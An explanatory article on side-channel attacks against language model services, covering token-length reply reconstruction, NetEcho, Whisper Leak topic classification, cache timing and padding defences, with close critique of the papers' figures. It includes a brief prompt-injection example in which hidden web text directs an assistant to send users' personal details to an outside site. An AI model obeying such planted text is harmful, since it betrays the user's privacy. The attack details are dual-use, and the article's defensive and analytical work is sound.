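# Side-channel attacks on language model systems: timing, resource exhaustion and information leakage

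## How a language model service works and where it leaks

A side-channel attack infers a secret from how a system behaves, such as how long it takes or how large its messages are, without reading the secret itself. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) traces the idea to cryptography, where attackers worked out a device's secret key by measuring its power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Researchers have since found that the same approach works on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and debts and rely on encryption to keep the conversation private, but many of the attacks work without breaking the encryption.

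A side channel is an observable by-product of computation, such as time, size or memory use, that depends on secret data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, lists timing, memory usage and input/output patterns as typical sources.

The textbook timing attack targets a decryption program that works through a secret key one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is a 1. By timing the program on many different messages, an attacker can work out which bits are 1s and recover the key without breaking the cipher. The usual fix is to make the program do the same work whatever the key. Language model services, however, have a strong incentive to let the amount of work vary. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, point out that many recent methods for speeding up models save work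 on easy text but may save nothing on hard text, so the speed depends on the content.

If some inputs take far more work to process than others, an attacker can also send those inputs on purpose to make the service slow down, stop or become too expensive to run. This attack, called resource exhaustion, does not steal information.

### From the keyboard to the reply

Suppose someone sends a chatbot a question about a medical symptom. The browser encrypts the text with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, and sends it to the provider. Anyone on the path between the browser and the provider can't read the question but can see where the traffic is going, when it left and how many bytes it contains. Carlini and Nasr used the destination address and port in their experiments to identify packets bound for one language model provider.

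The provider's server decrypts the question and splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes as single units. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, but individual tokens vary a lot. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to its token-splitting software, shows the phrase "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space counts as part of the token that follows it. Nobody on the network can see this step, but the uneven token lengths matter a great deal once the server sends its reply.

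The request then joins a queue. A provider serves many customer accounts, or tenants, on the same machines, and a scheduler decides whose request runs next. A tenant can see only how long its own requests take and the order in which they return, but even this can leak information. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a paper on the limits of hiding cache reuse between tenants, quotes a description of PromptPeek, an attack in which the attacker submits a mixture of dummy requests and guesses, then watches the order in which they return to learn whether a guessed token was right.

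When the request's turn comes, the model begins with prefill, in which it processes the whole prompt before generating any output. Today's language models can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so this phase is quick for the amount of text it covers. For each token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. To choose the next token, the model compares its current position with the keys of all the earlier tokens and draws most heavily on the values of those that match best. A token's keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

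Prefill is visible from outside as part of the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the reply. A long prompt or a busy queue lengthens this delay. Many services shorten it with a prompt cache, which keeps the KV cache after a request ends and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the server can skip some of the work. Du and colleagues explain that this lets an attacker test what other customers' prompts begin with.

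Next comes decode, in which the model writes the reply one token after another. It has to go in order because each token depends on all the tokens before it. Carlini and Nasr draw attention to an asymmetry here: checking that a run of tokens is right takes much less time than generating the same run, since a model can check many positions at once. Speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, takes advantage of this, and as a result predictable text comes out faster. Leaving such tricks aside, the time for a whole reply is roughly

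total time ≈ time to first token + (number of remaining tokens × time per token).

An observer can estimate the length of a reply from the total time it takes. If they can also time the individual pieces of the reply, they can see where the model sped up and where it slowed down.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI notes that these reasoning tokens do not appear in the answer text but are still billed as output. An observer cannot read them either, but they take time to generate, so a long delay before a short answer suggests that the model produced many of them.

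Chatbots stream their replies, sending them piece by piece as the model generates them, so that users don't have to wait for the complete text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this when Carlini and Nasr wrote in 2024. Some services send each token as soon as it exists, and others collect several into one message. TLS divides traffic into records and encrypts each one separately, so a streamed reply crosses the network as a series of small encrypted records, each with its own size and arrival time.

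### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

McDonald and Bar Or give the relation between a message before encryption (the plaintext) and after it (the ciphertext) as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + constant.

The constant accounts for the fixed number of bytes that encryption adds to each record. Some ciphers work on blocks of, for example, 16 bytes and may round every message up to a whole number of blocks, which would make most short tokens appear the same length. The ciphers that modern TLS uses don't round messages up this way.

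Suppose a service streams two tokens from the phrase above, " is" and " great", each in its own record with 30 bytes of fixed extras. The observer sees a record of 33 bytes and then one of 36. Subtracting 30 gives the exact token lengths, 3 and 6 bytes, which are most likely a two-letter word and a five-letter word, each with its leading space. The observer cannot tell from the records whether the second word is "great", "cheap" or "wrong", since all three have five letters. An observer who does not know the size of the extras can find it by sending a few questions to the same service, and even without it can see that the second record is 3 bytes longer than the first.

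*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current edition of the standard, states that TLS does not hide the length of the data. It adds that either end of the connection may pad its records, adding meaningless data to disguise their true size. GnuTLS, a software library that implements TLS, leaves the amount of padding for each message to the application. Its manual warns that even padded messages may reveal their length through the time that software takes to process them.

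### Why the timing survives the journey

Timing attacks on older targets are hard to carry out from a distance. Carlini and Nasr give the example of a program that may run a millionth of a second faster when the data it needs is already in the processor's fastest memory. Delays on an internet connection commonly vary by a thousand times as much, so an attacker must either repeat the measurement a great many times or be very close to the machine.

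Network noise is barely an obstacle to timing attacks on language models, because the models are so slow. Carlini and Nasr observe that a model often takes a fraction of a second to generate a token. If a shortcut lets the service produce three tokens in the time of one, the gap between packets changes by more than ordinary network noise can hide. Faster hardware makes the change smaller, but even at 100 tokens per second each token takes 10 milliseconds, ten thousand times the microsecond differences that older attacks relied on. A reply of several hundred tokens also gives the attacker several hundred measurements, which averages out some of the noise.

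Record sizes are even easier to measure, because network congestion delays a record but does not change its length. An observer across the country therefore sees the same sizes as one in the next room.

### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can learn depends on where they sit, and published attacks assume very different positions. Four of them cover the cases here.

A network observer sees encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt or change it. McDonald and Bar Or consider an internet provider, a government agency or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi, and Carlini and Nasr add someone who has broken into a router along the way. The observer sees the size, time and direction of each record, and usually knows which company is at the other end. To interpret this data, the observer first sends their own questions to the same service, captures the traffic and trains a classifier (a program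 that sorts examples into categories) on it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) also considers AI agents, programs that combine a language model with tools and memory to carry out tasks on their own. It assumes that when several agents cooperate, the observer sees their traffic with the model service but not the traffic between agents.

An attacker can be another tenant of the same service, using an ordinary account in the normal way. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of consumer software for running models, the attacker has valid access to the shared service but cannot read another tenant's prompt, saved state or process memory. This attacker sees only their own requests, not the victim's traffic, and infers from the delays whether someone else's earlier request left stored work behind. *Where the Savings Go* quotes a defence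 named CachePrune that models everything the attacker observes as a single yes-or-no answer about whether a test prompt reused stored work, but a tenant who can send thousands of test prompts may still learn a lot.

Someone who supplies text or requests controls part of what the model processes. Carlini and Nasr imagine a malicious company that offers a research tool built on another firm's language model. The company writes the template around the user's question and can make the user's device send many variations of it. It can measure how long each reply takes, but it can't see the user's private input or the model's replies. Stealing information this way requires a demanding set-up, which Carlini and Nasr concede may seem extremely strong. Resource exhaustion requires much less, because an attacker who only wants to waste the victim's computation or money doesn't need to observe the response.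 They can send requests that take a lot of computation, or leave text on a web page where someone's agent will read it.

Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. For example, a blog post might contain a hidden line telling an assistant to send the user's stored personal details to an outside website.

A program on the same computer as the model is the closest of the four. It might be an app the user installed for an unrelated purpose. The operating system stops it from reading the model's memory, but the two programs share the processor's cache, a small, fast hardware memory for recently used data (different from the KV cache). By timing its own use of that cache, the spying program can tell which areas of shared memory another program has just touched. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) uses such traces to reconstruct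 the replies of a model running entirely on the user's machine, where there may be no network traffic to watch. How much is visible depends on the set-up, and the same paper notes that one earlier attack has nothing to observe when the whole model fits in the graphics processor's memory, as it commonly does on home computers.

### How researchers score an attack

Many of these attacks end with the attacker guessing whether a conversation is about a topic of interest. Precision and recall measure how good these guesses are. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker flags.

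High precision is harder to achieve than high recall when the target is rare. Suppose an internet provider is looking for a forbidden topic that appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, about the ratio McDonald and Bar Or use for their more realistic estimates. Its classifier catches 99% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million ordinary conversations and 100 forbidden ones, it flags 99 correctly and 10,000 by mistake. Recall is 99%, but precision is below 1%, and almost everyone the provider investigates has done nothing of interest. Demanding stronger evidence before flagging a conversation usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a high score on one means little without the score on the other.

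An attack's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test cases. In a closed-world test, every case belongs to one of the categories the attacker trained on. Carlini and Nasr begin with the simplest version, in which the user sends one of two known prompts and the attacker has to identify which, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Success in such a test shows that the timing carries information about the prompt, but it does not give the error rate on real traffic, where users can ask anything and most prompts are unlike anything in the attacker's training data.

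## Reading a reply from the lengths of its tokens

In March 2024 four researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel announced that they could often work out what a chatbot had written from the lengths of its tokens alone. They tested the attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024). It was the first attack of this kind to attract wide notice. The technology site Ars Technica covered it, and OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid the researchers for reporting the flaw.

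The attacker watches network traffic as a chatbot streams its reply. The user's prompt usually travels as a single encrypted message, so the attacker can learn little from it beyond its total length. The attacker therefore targets the reply, which often reveals what the user asked. For instance, a chatbot that declines to help with a phishing email usually mentions phishing in the refusal.

### From packet sizes to sentences

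In *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, Cloudflare, which runs network services and hosts AI models for other companies, describes asking a model about Portugal and recording the encrypted packets. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried the four-character token "Port", while the second was 93 bytes long and carried the two-character token "ug".

95 − 4 = 91 and 93 − 2 = 91

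Each packet therefore has 91 bytes of wrapping around its token.

At the time, each message from ChatGPT and Copilot repeated the whole reply so far, with the newest text at the end, so Weiss and colleagues subtracted the size of each message from the size of the next.

They then split the sequence of lengths into rough sentences at each token of length 1. Such a token is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because even "a" counts as two characters with its leading space. Length alone doesn't distinguish a comma from a full stop, so some pieces are only parts of sentences.

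Turning the lengths back into words is much harder. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." produces the lengths

1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1

but so does "I know some stories about your town." and so does "I want four tickets under your name." Weiss and colleagues give an idea of the scale with the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", where the blanks take a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. They count at least 880 nouns of the first length and 905 of the second, which makes nearly 800,000 possible sentences with only two words unknown.

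Only the first of the three sentences above sounds like a chatbot, though. Assistants often reuse openings such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for", and an observer who recognises that opening from its token lengths has little more than the name of the dish left to guess. Numbered lists also produce a recognisable pattern of short tokens at the start of each item.

To exploit these habits, Weiss and colleagues trained T5, a language model suited to translation, to translate token lengths into English. For training examples, they took about 570,000 general questions and the first reply to each from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations generated with GPT-4 Turbo. They trained one copy of the model to guess how replies begin and a second to guess the later sentences. The second copy also received the guess for the previous sentence, since advice on how to apply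 an itch cream may well lead to advice on how often to use it. Each copy generates several candidates, and the attack keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

In the rash example, the attack produced "I need some details" where the chatbot had written "more details", and in the next sentence it produced "feel like" where the chatbot had written "look like". The wrong and right words all have four letters, so nothing in the traffic could have corrected the errors.

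### How often it worked

Weiss and colleagues scored each guess by cosine similarity. A separate program turns the guess and the original into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. They counted a score above 0.5 as finding the topic and above 0.9 as an accurate reconstruction. To check the lower threshold, they showed 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people, most of whom thought that a guess scoring above about 0.5 revealed the content or topic of the original.

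This standard is generous. The attack guessed that a reply about foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" was about foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation", and the guess passed with a score of 0.53. It would correctly tell a reader that the user had asked about diet, but not why. A guess that scored 0.92 matched the opening of a reply about the legal side of divorce, except that it replaced "important" with "potential" and "couples" with "someone".

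The paper's headline figures differ between its two versions. The first version, which Weiss and colleagues released in March 2024, reports reconstructing 29% of replies and inferring the topic of 55%. The peer-reviewed version, from the USENIX Security conference that August, gives 27% and 53%. The detailed results show that these figures cover only the opening segment of each reply, roughly the first sentence, although both summaries call them shares of the assistant's "responses". Replies in the data averaged more than 12 sentences.

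| Version | Opening: topic found | Opening: reconstructed | Whole reply: topic found | Whole reply: reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 54.5% | 28.9% | 38.0% | 5.5% |
| August 2024 | 52.8% | 27.1% | 38.0% | 8.8% |

For the later version, Weiss and colleagues removed test prompts that closely matched a training prompt, a step the earlier version does not mention. The removal may explain the small drop in the headline figures, but it can't explain why the share of whole replies reconstructed went up.

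The attack depends heavily on the attacker's training data. When the researchers trained the same model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, it identified the topic of about 5% of openings. When they asked GPT-4 to infer the text from the token lengths, the figure was 0.07%. The full attack's success rate fell from 53% to 28% on topics outside its training data, which is still substantial but suggests that an attacker would do best to prepare for a particular subject.

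Most of the results were also lower on real network traffic. The attack found the topic of 38% of openings in ChatGPT's browser version, 41% in Copilot and 18% in OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs. At busy times, when the services grouped more tokens together, Copilot's figure dropped to 30%. The researchers present the Copilot result as evidence that an attack trained on one assistant works against another, but they list both assistants as running on GPT-4.

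Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" when it tried other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker cannot check a guess against the actual reply. A guess that gets only the conjunctions right may look as convincing as one that is nearly perfect. The model's confidence helps to choose among candidates, but a reply that begins unusually can still produce a fluent and wrong guess. This is a serious limitation for an employer or a police force acting on individual conversations, though it matters less to someone who just wants leads to follow up.

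### Hiding the length with padding

Weiss and colleagues suggested three defences. A service can add random padding to each message, which uses more bandwidth. It can send several tokens together (token batching), which makes the text appear in jumps. Or it can send the whole reply at once, which hides the individual token lengths completely but makes the user wait.

Cloudflare chose padding. Its service already wrapped each token in a small structured message, so the engineers added a field called "p" containing a random number of meaningless characters. Customers did not have to change anything because their software ignores the field. In Cloudflare's sample stream, the two-character token " a" has 29 characters of padding and the nine-character token " southern" has only 2. The message with the shorter token is therefore 20 bytes longer, and an eavesdropper can't find a token's length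 by subtracting the size of the fixed wrapping.

Cloudflare applied the change to Workers AI, where it runs models itself, and to AI Gateway, a relay between applications and other companies' models. It reported no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the attack on its services.

Weiss and colleagues began contacting the affected vendors on 1 February 2024, and most patched their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not answer repeated messages over six weeks. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had added a field named "obfuscation" to its streamed responses, that Microsoft's Azure cloud had copied it, and that Mistral had a similar "p" parameter. It also listed xAI among the companies with protections. OpenAI's API includes the obfuscation field by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

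Padding hides the exact token lengths that the 2024 attack needs. It doesn't change the timing of the messages, and McDonald and Bar Or found that it only partly protects against the easier task of recognising a conversation's topic.

### What NetEcho adds

In *NetEcho* (October 2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues claim to recover whole conversations, including the user's prompts, from services that already pad or batch their tokens. They report an average success rate of 95%, but this figure depends on what they attacked and how they counted successes, so it does not by itself show that padding and batching have failed.

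Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which model is in use, has an account on the same application and has already sent it thousands of similar questions, recording the traffic for each. They imagine a curious co-worker who uses the same medical or legal tool as the victim. In the main experiments, the victims' questions came from the same collections as the attacker's and fell into ten known topics, so this was a closed-world test.

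The attack first classifies the victim's traffic by topic and finds recorded conversations whose traffic looks similar. A language model on the attacker's machine then writes a reply in the style of those examples whose tokens must match the observed lengths. A second model proposes prompts that could have led to such a reply. The attacker sends these prompts to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's and uses the best matches as examples for another attempt, up to three times.

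This loop partly addresses Cloudflare's point about checking guesses. A guess that produces very different traffic is probably wrong, and Zhang and colleagues also found that their model's confidence was noticeably lower when it had started from the wrong topic. Neither test proves a guess right, since different conversations can produce the same traffic.

The choice of targets matters more. Zhang and colleagues sort services into seven kinds and attack all but the one that covers the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots. By then, those chatbots combined padding with batching, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The other six kinds stream without padding, rely on batching alone, or lose their padding on the way to the user.

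The padding gets lost because many applications have two connections, and the provider's padding protects only the first. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's model receives the padded reply on its own server, extracts the text and streams it to the patient's browser. Popular open-source chatbot software streams the text token by token without adding padding, so an observer on the patient's Wi-Fi can see the token lengths, as was possible in 2024.

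With the medical prompts, an attack could also count as successful without revealing which symptoms the patient had. Zhang and colleagues call an attempt successful if the average similarity of the recovered prompt and reply reaches 50%, and the medical prompts already resemble one another because they all ask which disease on a list fits a set of symptoms. The prompts the attack retrieved from its own records had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victims' prompts before any rewriting, and the finished guesses scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

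The legal documents are a better test, because the retrieved prompts started at only 0.47. The attack raised this to between 0.54 and 0.58. The gain was much larger for replies from a chatbot built on GPT-4o that streamed single tokens. Their character-by-character similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.86, so the lengths helped the attacker recover the actual wording. For the GPT-4o API, which batched about two tokens per packet, it rose only to 0.49, and the similarity in meaning ended slightly below its starting point. The researchers consider batching a weak defence, but it removed most of the attack's gain in character-by-character similarity.

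A larger trial with 100 legal topics of very uneven size had success rates of 98% for the chatbot and 88% for the API. Building its records cost $1,000. The main experiments cost about $55 in fees for 1,200 conversations, and the recovery took about 150 hours of processor time.

Zhang and colleagues simulated how padding that reaches the user intact would affect topic recognition, but they did not test it against full recovery. The padding made the token lengths useless, so the attacker had only the timing, which shows how many tokens arrived together. For the GPT-4o services, timing alone identified the topic in 10% to 11% of cases, about the same as guessing among ten topics. For DeepSeek's services, it identified the topic in 54% to 73% of cases, because DeepSeek's model can produce several tokens in one step and the number depends on the text.

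NetEcho therefore shows that a provider can't fix the leak once for everyone who builds on its models. It doesn't rule out that padding hides token lengths when a service applies it all the way to the user. Its result for the GPT-4o API may also be out of date. Zhang and colleagues knew of no API except Cloudflare's that claimed to pad, but OpenAI's documentation describes padding as the default.

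An application developer can close the gap by padding the last connection too, but this requires changing the format in which the application streams text, and common chatbot frameworks have no built-in support for it. Adding decoy packets is not an easy substitute. In another simulation, inserting copies of existing packets made little difference in most cases until the decoys equalled half the original traffic, and for the GPT-based chatbot they made little difference even then. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* recommends that services disguise packet sizes, timing and bursts together, because an attacker can combine any of these patterns left exposed.

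## Recognising a conversation's topic: Whisper Leak

An observer can learn whether someone is asking about a particular topic without recovering any of the words. McDonald and Bar Or, two Microsoft researchers, tested this simpler attack on 28 models and published it in November 2025 under the name Whisper Leak. For most of the models, their classifiers could tell encrypted conversations about money laundering from unrelated ones almost perfectly. They also projected that an internet provider could search for one such conversation among 10,000 others without raising any false alarms, but they used far too few test questions to support this much stronger claim.

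The token-length attack of 2024 needs the length of each token, so it works less well when a service sends several tokens together. Whisper Leak uses the sizes and arrival times of whatever records the service sends, and its classifier learns from examples which patterns go with the topic. Replies to similar questions probably share much of their wording and structure, so their traffic looks alike even when the observer can't tell which words produced it.

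### Training a classifier on one question

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic and had a language model write 100 questions about it, including "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" and "What are the penalties for money laundering under federal law?" For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions, on subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and coding bootcamps, from a public collection released by the question-and-answer site Quora.

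The researchers sent each money-laundering question to each model 100 times and each Quora question once, for up to 21,716 conversations per model. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical, because a provider's cache might otherwise have sped up the repeated questions and given the classifier a misleading clue. They mixed the two kinds of question together in random order and set the models to vary their wording between replies. For each reply, they recorded the size of every TLS record and the gap before the next one.

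They trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings:

- LightGBM builds a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
- An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of what it has read.
- DistilBERT is a small language model that has already learned from a large amount of English text. McDonald and Bar Or sorted the sizes and the gaps into 50 levels each and gave DistilBERT a new "word" for every level, so that it could read the traffic like a sentence.

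Each classifier had to recognise 20 versions of the question that were not in its training data. McDonald and Bar Or repeated the experiment five times, with a different random 20 each time, and reported the median score.

This test is easier than it sounds because many of the versions are almost the same. A classifier trained on "Is money laundering illegal?" will easily recognise "Isn't money laundering illegal?" or "Hey, is money laundering illegal?" None of the 100 is about how criminals launder money or how banks catch them. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can recognise one question when it is reworded, but not that it can recognise the full range of questions about money laundering.

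*SkillWatermark* (2026), which proposes a different attack on AI agents, argues that because users can ask anything, attacks like Whisper Leak depend directly on whether the user's prompt appears in the training data. Whisper Leak's success on the 20 versions missing from that data shows that the prompt doesn't have to appear word for word. It is still unknown how far a prompt can differ from the training questions before the attack fails. McDonald and Bar Or did not try a wider range of related questions, though they suggest that training on one might improve the results.

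### How well the classifiers did

A classifier gives each conversation a probability of being about the target topic, and the attacker flags those above a chosen threshold. McDonald and Bar Or tried every threshold, plotted precision against recall and measured the area under the curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier scores 100%, while random guessing scores roughly the share of conversations about the target, which was a little under half in their test set.

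The table gives results for six of the 28 models. The size and timing columns each show the best result from the three classifiers.

| Model and service | Sizes only | Timing only | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft Azure | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
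| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Mistral Large had the highest score and Nova Lite the lowest. According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%.

Sizes revealed more than timing for 24 of the 28 models. The four exceptions were Google's three Gemini models and a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5. Gemini sends its replies in large pieces, about 18 tokens each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 55 for the two older versions, which obscures the sizes of individual tokens. Adding timing to sizes did not help for Mistral Large. For Claude 3 Haiku, which sent pieces of about six tokens, sizes and timing were equally useful, and combining them raised the score by 11 percentage points.

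The attack's success seems to depend on the service that runs a model as well as on the model itself. Conversation topics were easier to recognise when GPT-4o mini ran on OpenAI's own service than on Microsoft's Azure cloud, although both sent about one token at a time, and the same was true of two versions of GPT-4.1. Amazon's Nova Pro also sent single tokens, but the attack scored only 77.5% against it. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that differences in architecture may explain why some models resisted the attack, but they did not investigate this.

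### One conversation in 10,000

Nearly half the conversations in the test were about money laundering. On a real network the share would be tiny, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the target. They report that the attack still achieved 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall against 17 models, and at 50% recall against eight of them.

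Microsoft put this more strongly when it announced the research, writing that a government agency or internet provider could "reliably identify users" who ask about money laundering, political dissent or other monitored subjects. The researchers tested only money laundering.

The projected precision depends on how often the classifier flags an unrelated conversation by mistake:

precision = recall ÷ (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

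McDonald and Bar Or do not state how many unrelated questions they used to measure the false-alarm rate. If they set aside a fifth of their unrelated questions for testing, as they did with the money-laundering questions, they used about 2,343. The following arithmetic is not in the paper, but it reproduces several of the paper's projected figures from that number.

| False alarms among 2,343 questions | Recall | Calculated precision | Precision in the paper |
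|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The lowest AUPRC scores in the paper suggest the same conclusion. With 2,000 target conversations and 2,343 others, random guessing would score about 46%, and the four lowest scores are between 46.2% and 46.6%.

The results for OpenAI's o1-mini show how much a single false alarm can affect projected precision. At 50% recall, they are consistent with a classifier that caught 1,000 of the 2,000 target conversations and wrongly flagged one of the 2,343 others, giving a precision of 99.9% in the test. That is a false alarm rate of about 4.3 in 10,000. In the projected traffic, which has 10,000 other conversations for every target, the attacker would get about 8.5 false alarms for each target conversation found, and precision would fall to 10.5%.

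If the classifier raises no false alarms in the test, the formula gives 100% precision, however small the test is. At 50% recall, a single false alarm lowers the result to 10.5%, so no value between 10.5% and 100% is possible. "100% precision" therefore means only that the classifier raised no false alarms among about 2,343 questions.

Statisticians have a quick way to judge how much such a clean record proves. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a rate higher than that is unlikely. The shortcut is known as the rule of three, and here it gives

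3 ÷ 2,343 ≈ 0.13%.

A false-alarm rate of 0.13% sounds low, but it would produce about 13 false alarms in every 10,000 unrelated conversations. At 20% recall, the attacker would have a one-in-five chance of catching the single real conversation among them:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 12.8) ≈ 1.5%.

The data are therefore compatible with a precision of either 100% or 1.5%. The true figure may well be much higher than 1.5%, especially for the eight models that had no false alarms even at 50% recall, since an attacker who demands stronger evidence should make fewer mistakes. But we can't determine from this experiment how much higher it is. Even no false alarms on all 11,716 Quora questions would only rule out a precision below about 7% at 20% recall. To be reasonably sure that at least half the flagged conversations were about the target topic, the researchers would have needed about 150,000 unrelated test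 questions with no false alarms.

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) studies a similar attack, in which an observer works out which websites people visit over the anonymity network Tor. It handles this problem by correcting its precision figures for statistical uncertainty whenever a classifier has raised fewer than ten false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or made no such correction.

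"Whisper Leak" warns that its projections extrapolate from a small test to a very different mix of traffic, and says the results should be interpreted conservatively. It also says that the consistency across models suggests a real risk. This consistency is a fair reason to believe the leak is widespread, but it does little to narrow down the false-alarm rate, because the unrelated questions for every model came from the same collection.

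The choice of unrelated questions may also have made the task easier, because a random Quora question is rarely about financial crime. Real traffic would include some questions that are closer to the target, such as whether tax evasion is illegal or what happens to people who commit bank fraud. The replies to these may look much more like the target replies, and they are the most likely to mislead the classifier.

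### Could a real attacker do better?

McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, partly because attackers could collect more training data. In a larger experiment on GPT-4o, hosted on Microsoft Azure, they recorded 121,111 conversations and found that all three classifiers improved as the training data grew, with DistilBERT performing best. Attackers could also design better classifiers or analyse long conversations, which produce more traffic than the single questions in the experiment.

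Making the replies more random is unlikely to stop the attack. McDonald and Bar Or varied GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, from 0 to 1. They found no statistically significant difference in the attack's success between low and high settings.

Watching the same person over several conversations could help the attacker much more. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks about the target topic in two separate conversations, and the attacker accuses only users whose conversations are both flagged. With 20% recall and the pessimistic false-alarm rate of 0.13%, the attacker would catch 4% of the users of interest and wrongly flag fewer than two in a million of the others. About 70% of the accusations would be correct, compared with 1.5% for single conversations. It is optimistic to assume, as this calculation does, that mistakes on a user's two conversations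 are independent, because a tax lawyer whose first question resembles the target topic will probably ask another one like it.

McDonald and Bar Or also concede that network noise and more varied traffic might make the attack less effective, so their results still shouldn't be described as a "lower bound". They recorded the traffic on cloud computers that called each provider's API directly. A person using a chatbot app may be in the middle of a long conversation, and the app may package the reply differently.

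Running the attack on a large scale would take considerable effort too. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI agents on their computers, traffic analysis requires a place on the network to capture the traffic and separately trained classifiers for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or person responsible. Identification is less of a problem for an internet provider, which can usually connect traffic to a customer's account. But any attacker would need to train a new classifier for every topic and every service, and probably retrain it when a model changes.

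### Testing three defences

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to disguise the traffic. They chose GPT-4o mini for their main comparison because it was very vulnerable to the attack and the defences were unusually ineffective on it.

| Defence | How they tested it | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | New recordings from Azure with padding on and off | 97.5% | 92.9% |
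| Token batching, five at a time | Simulation using recorded OpenAI traffic | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Simulation using recorded OpenAI traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or think random padding doesn't remove the leak entirely, because the timing stays the same and the sizes together still form a recognisable pattern. The random amounts partly average out over a few hundred tokens, so a long reply still looks longer than a short one.

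In Whisper Leak, attacks using timing alone scored up to 81.8% for GPT-4o mini on Azure, whereas in NetEcho Zhang and colleagues found timing no better than guessing for GPT-4o services. But NetEcho's task was to choose among ten topics in the same professional field, while Whisper Leak's was to separate one narrow question from a random assortment.

Token batching was highly effective for most models in the simulations, and McDonald and Bar Or estimate that groups of five or more tokens would remove most of the risk. They could not explain why it helped GPT-4o mini so little. Results from real services were less encouraging. The attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time, and 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent six. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that providers probably group tokens to reduce the number of messages or screen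 updates, not to protect privacy.

**Packet injection** adds fake packets of realistic sizes to the stream at random moments. The user gets each token as quickly as before, but the service sends two to three times as much data. The benefit varied widely between models. When the classifier used only sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but rose slightly, from 81.0% to 81.7%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it used only timing, the reduction ranged from nothing to about 8 percentage points.

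### Why Microsoft considers padding sufficient

McDonald and Bar Or conclude that padding probably weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk with current techniques, even though the score is still 92.9%. Their projections for the 28 unprotected models help explain why. All 17 models with an AUPRC above 97% allowed 100% precision at 20% recall. Among the 11 models with lower scores, the highest precision was 4%, even at 10% recall. Searching for a rare topic is only feasible if false alarms are extremely rare, and they can become too common while a classifier's overall score falls by only a few points.

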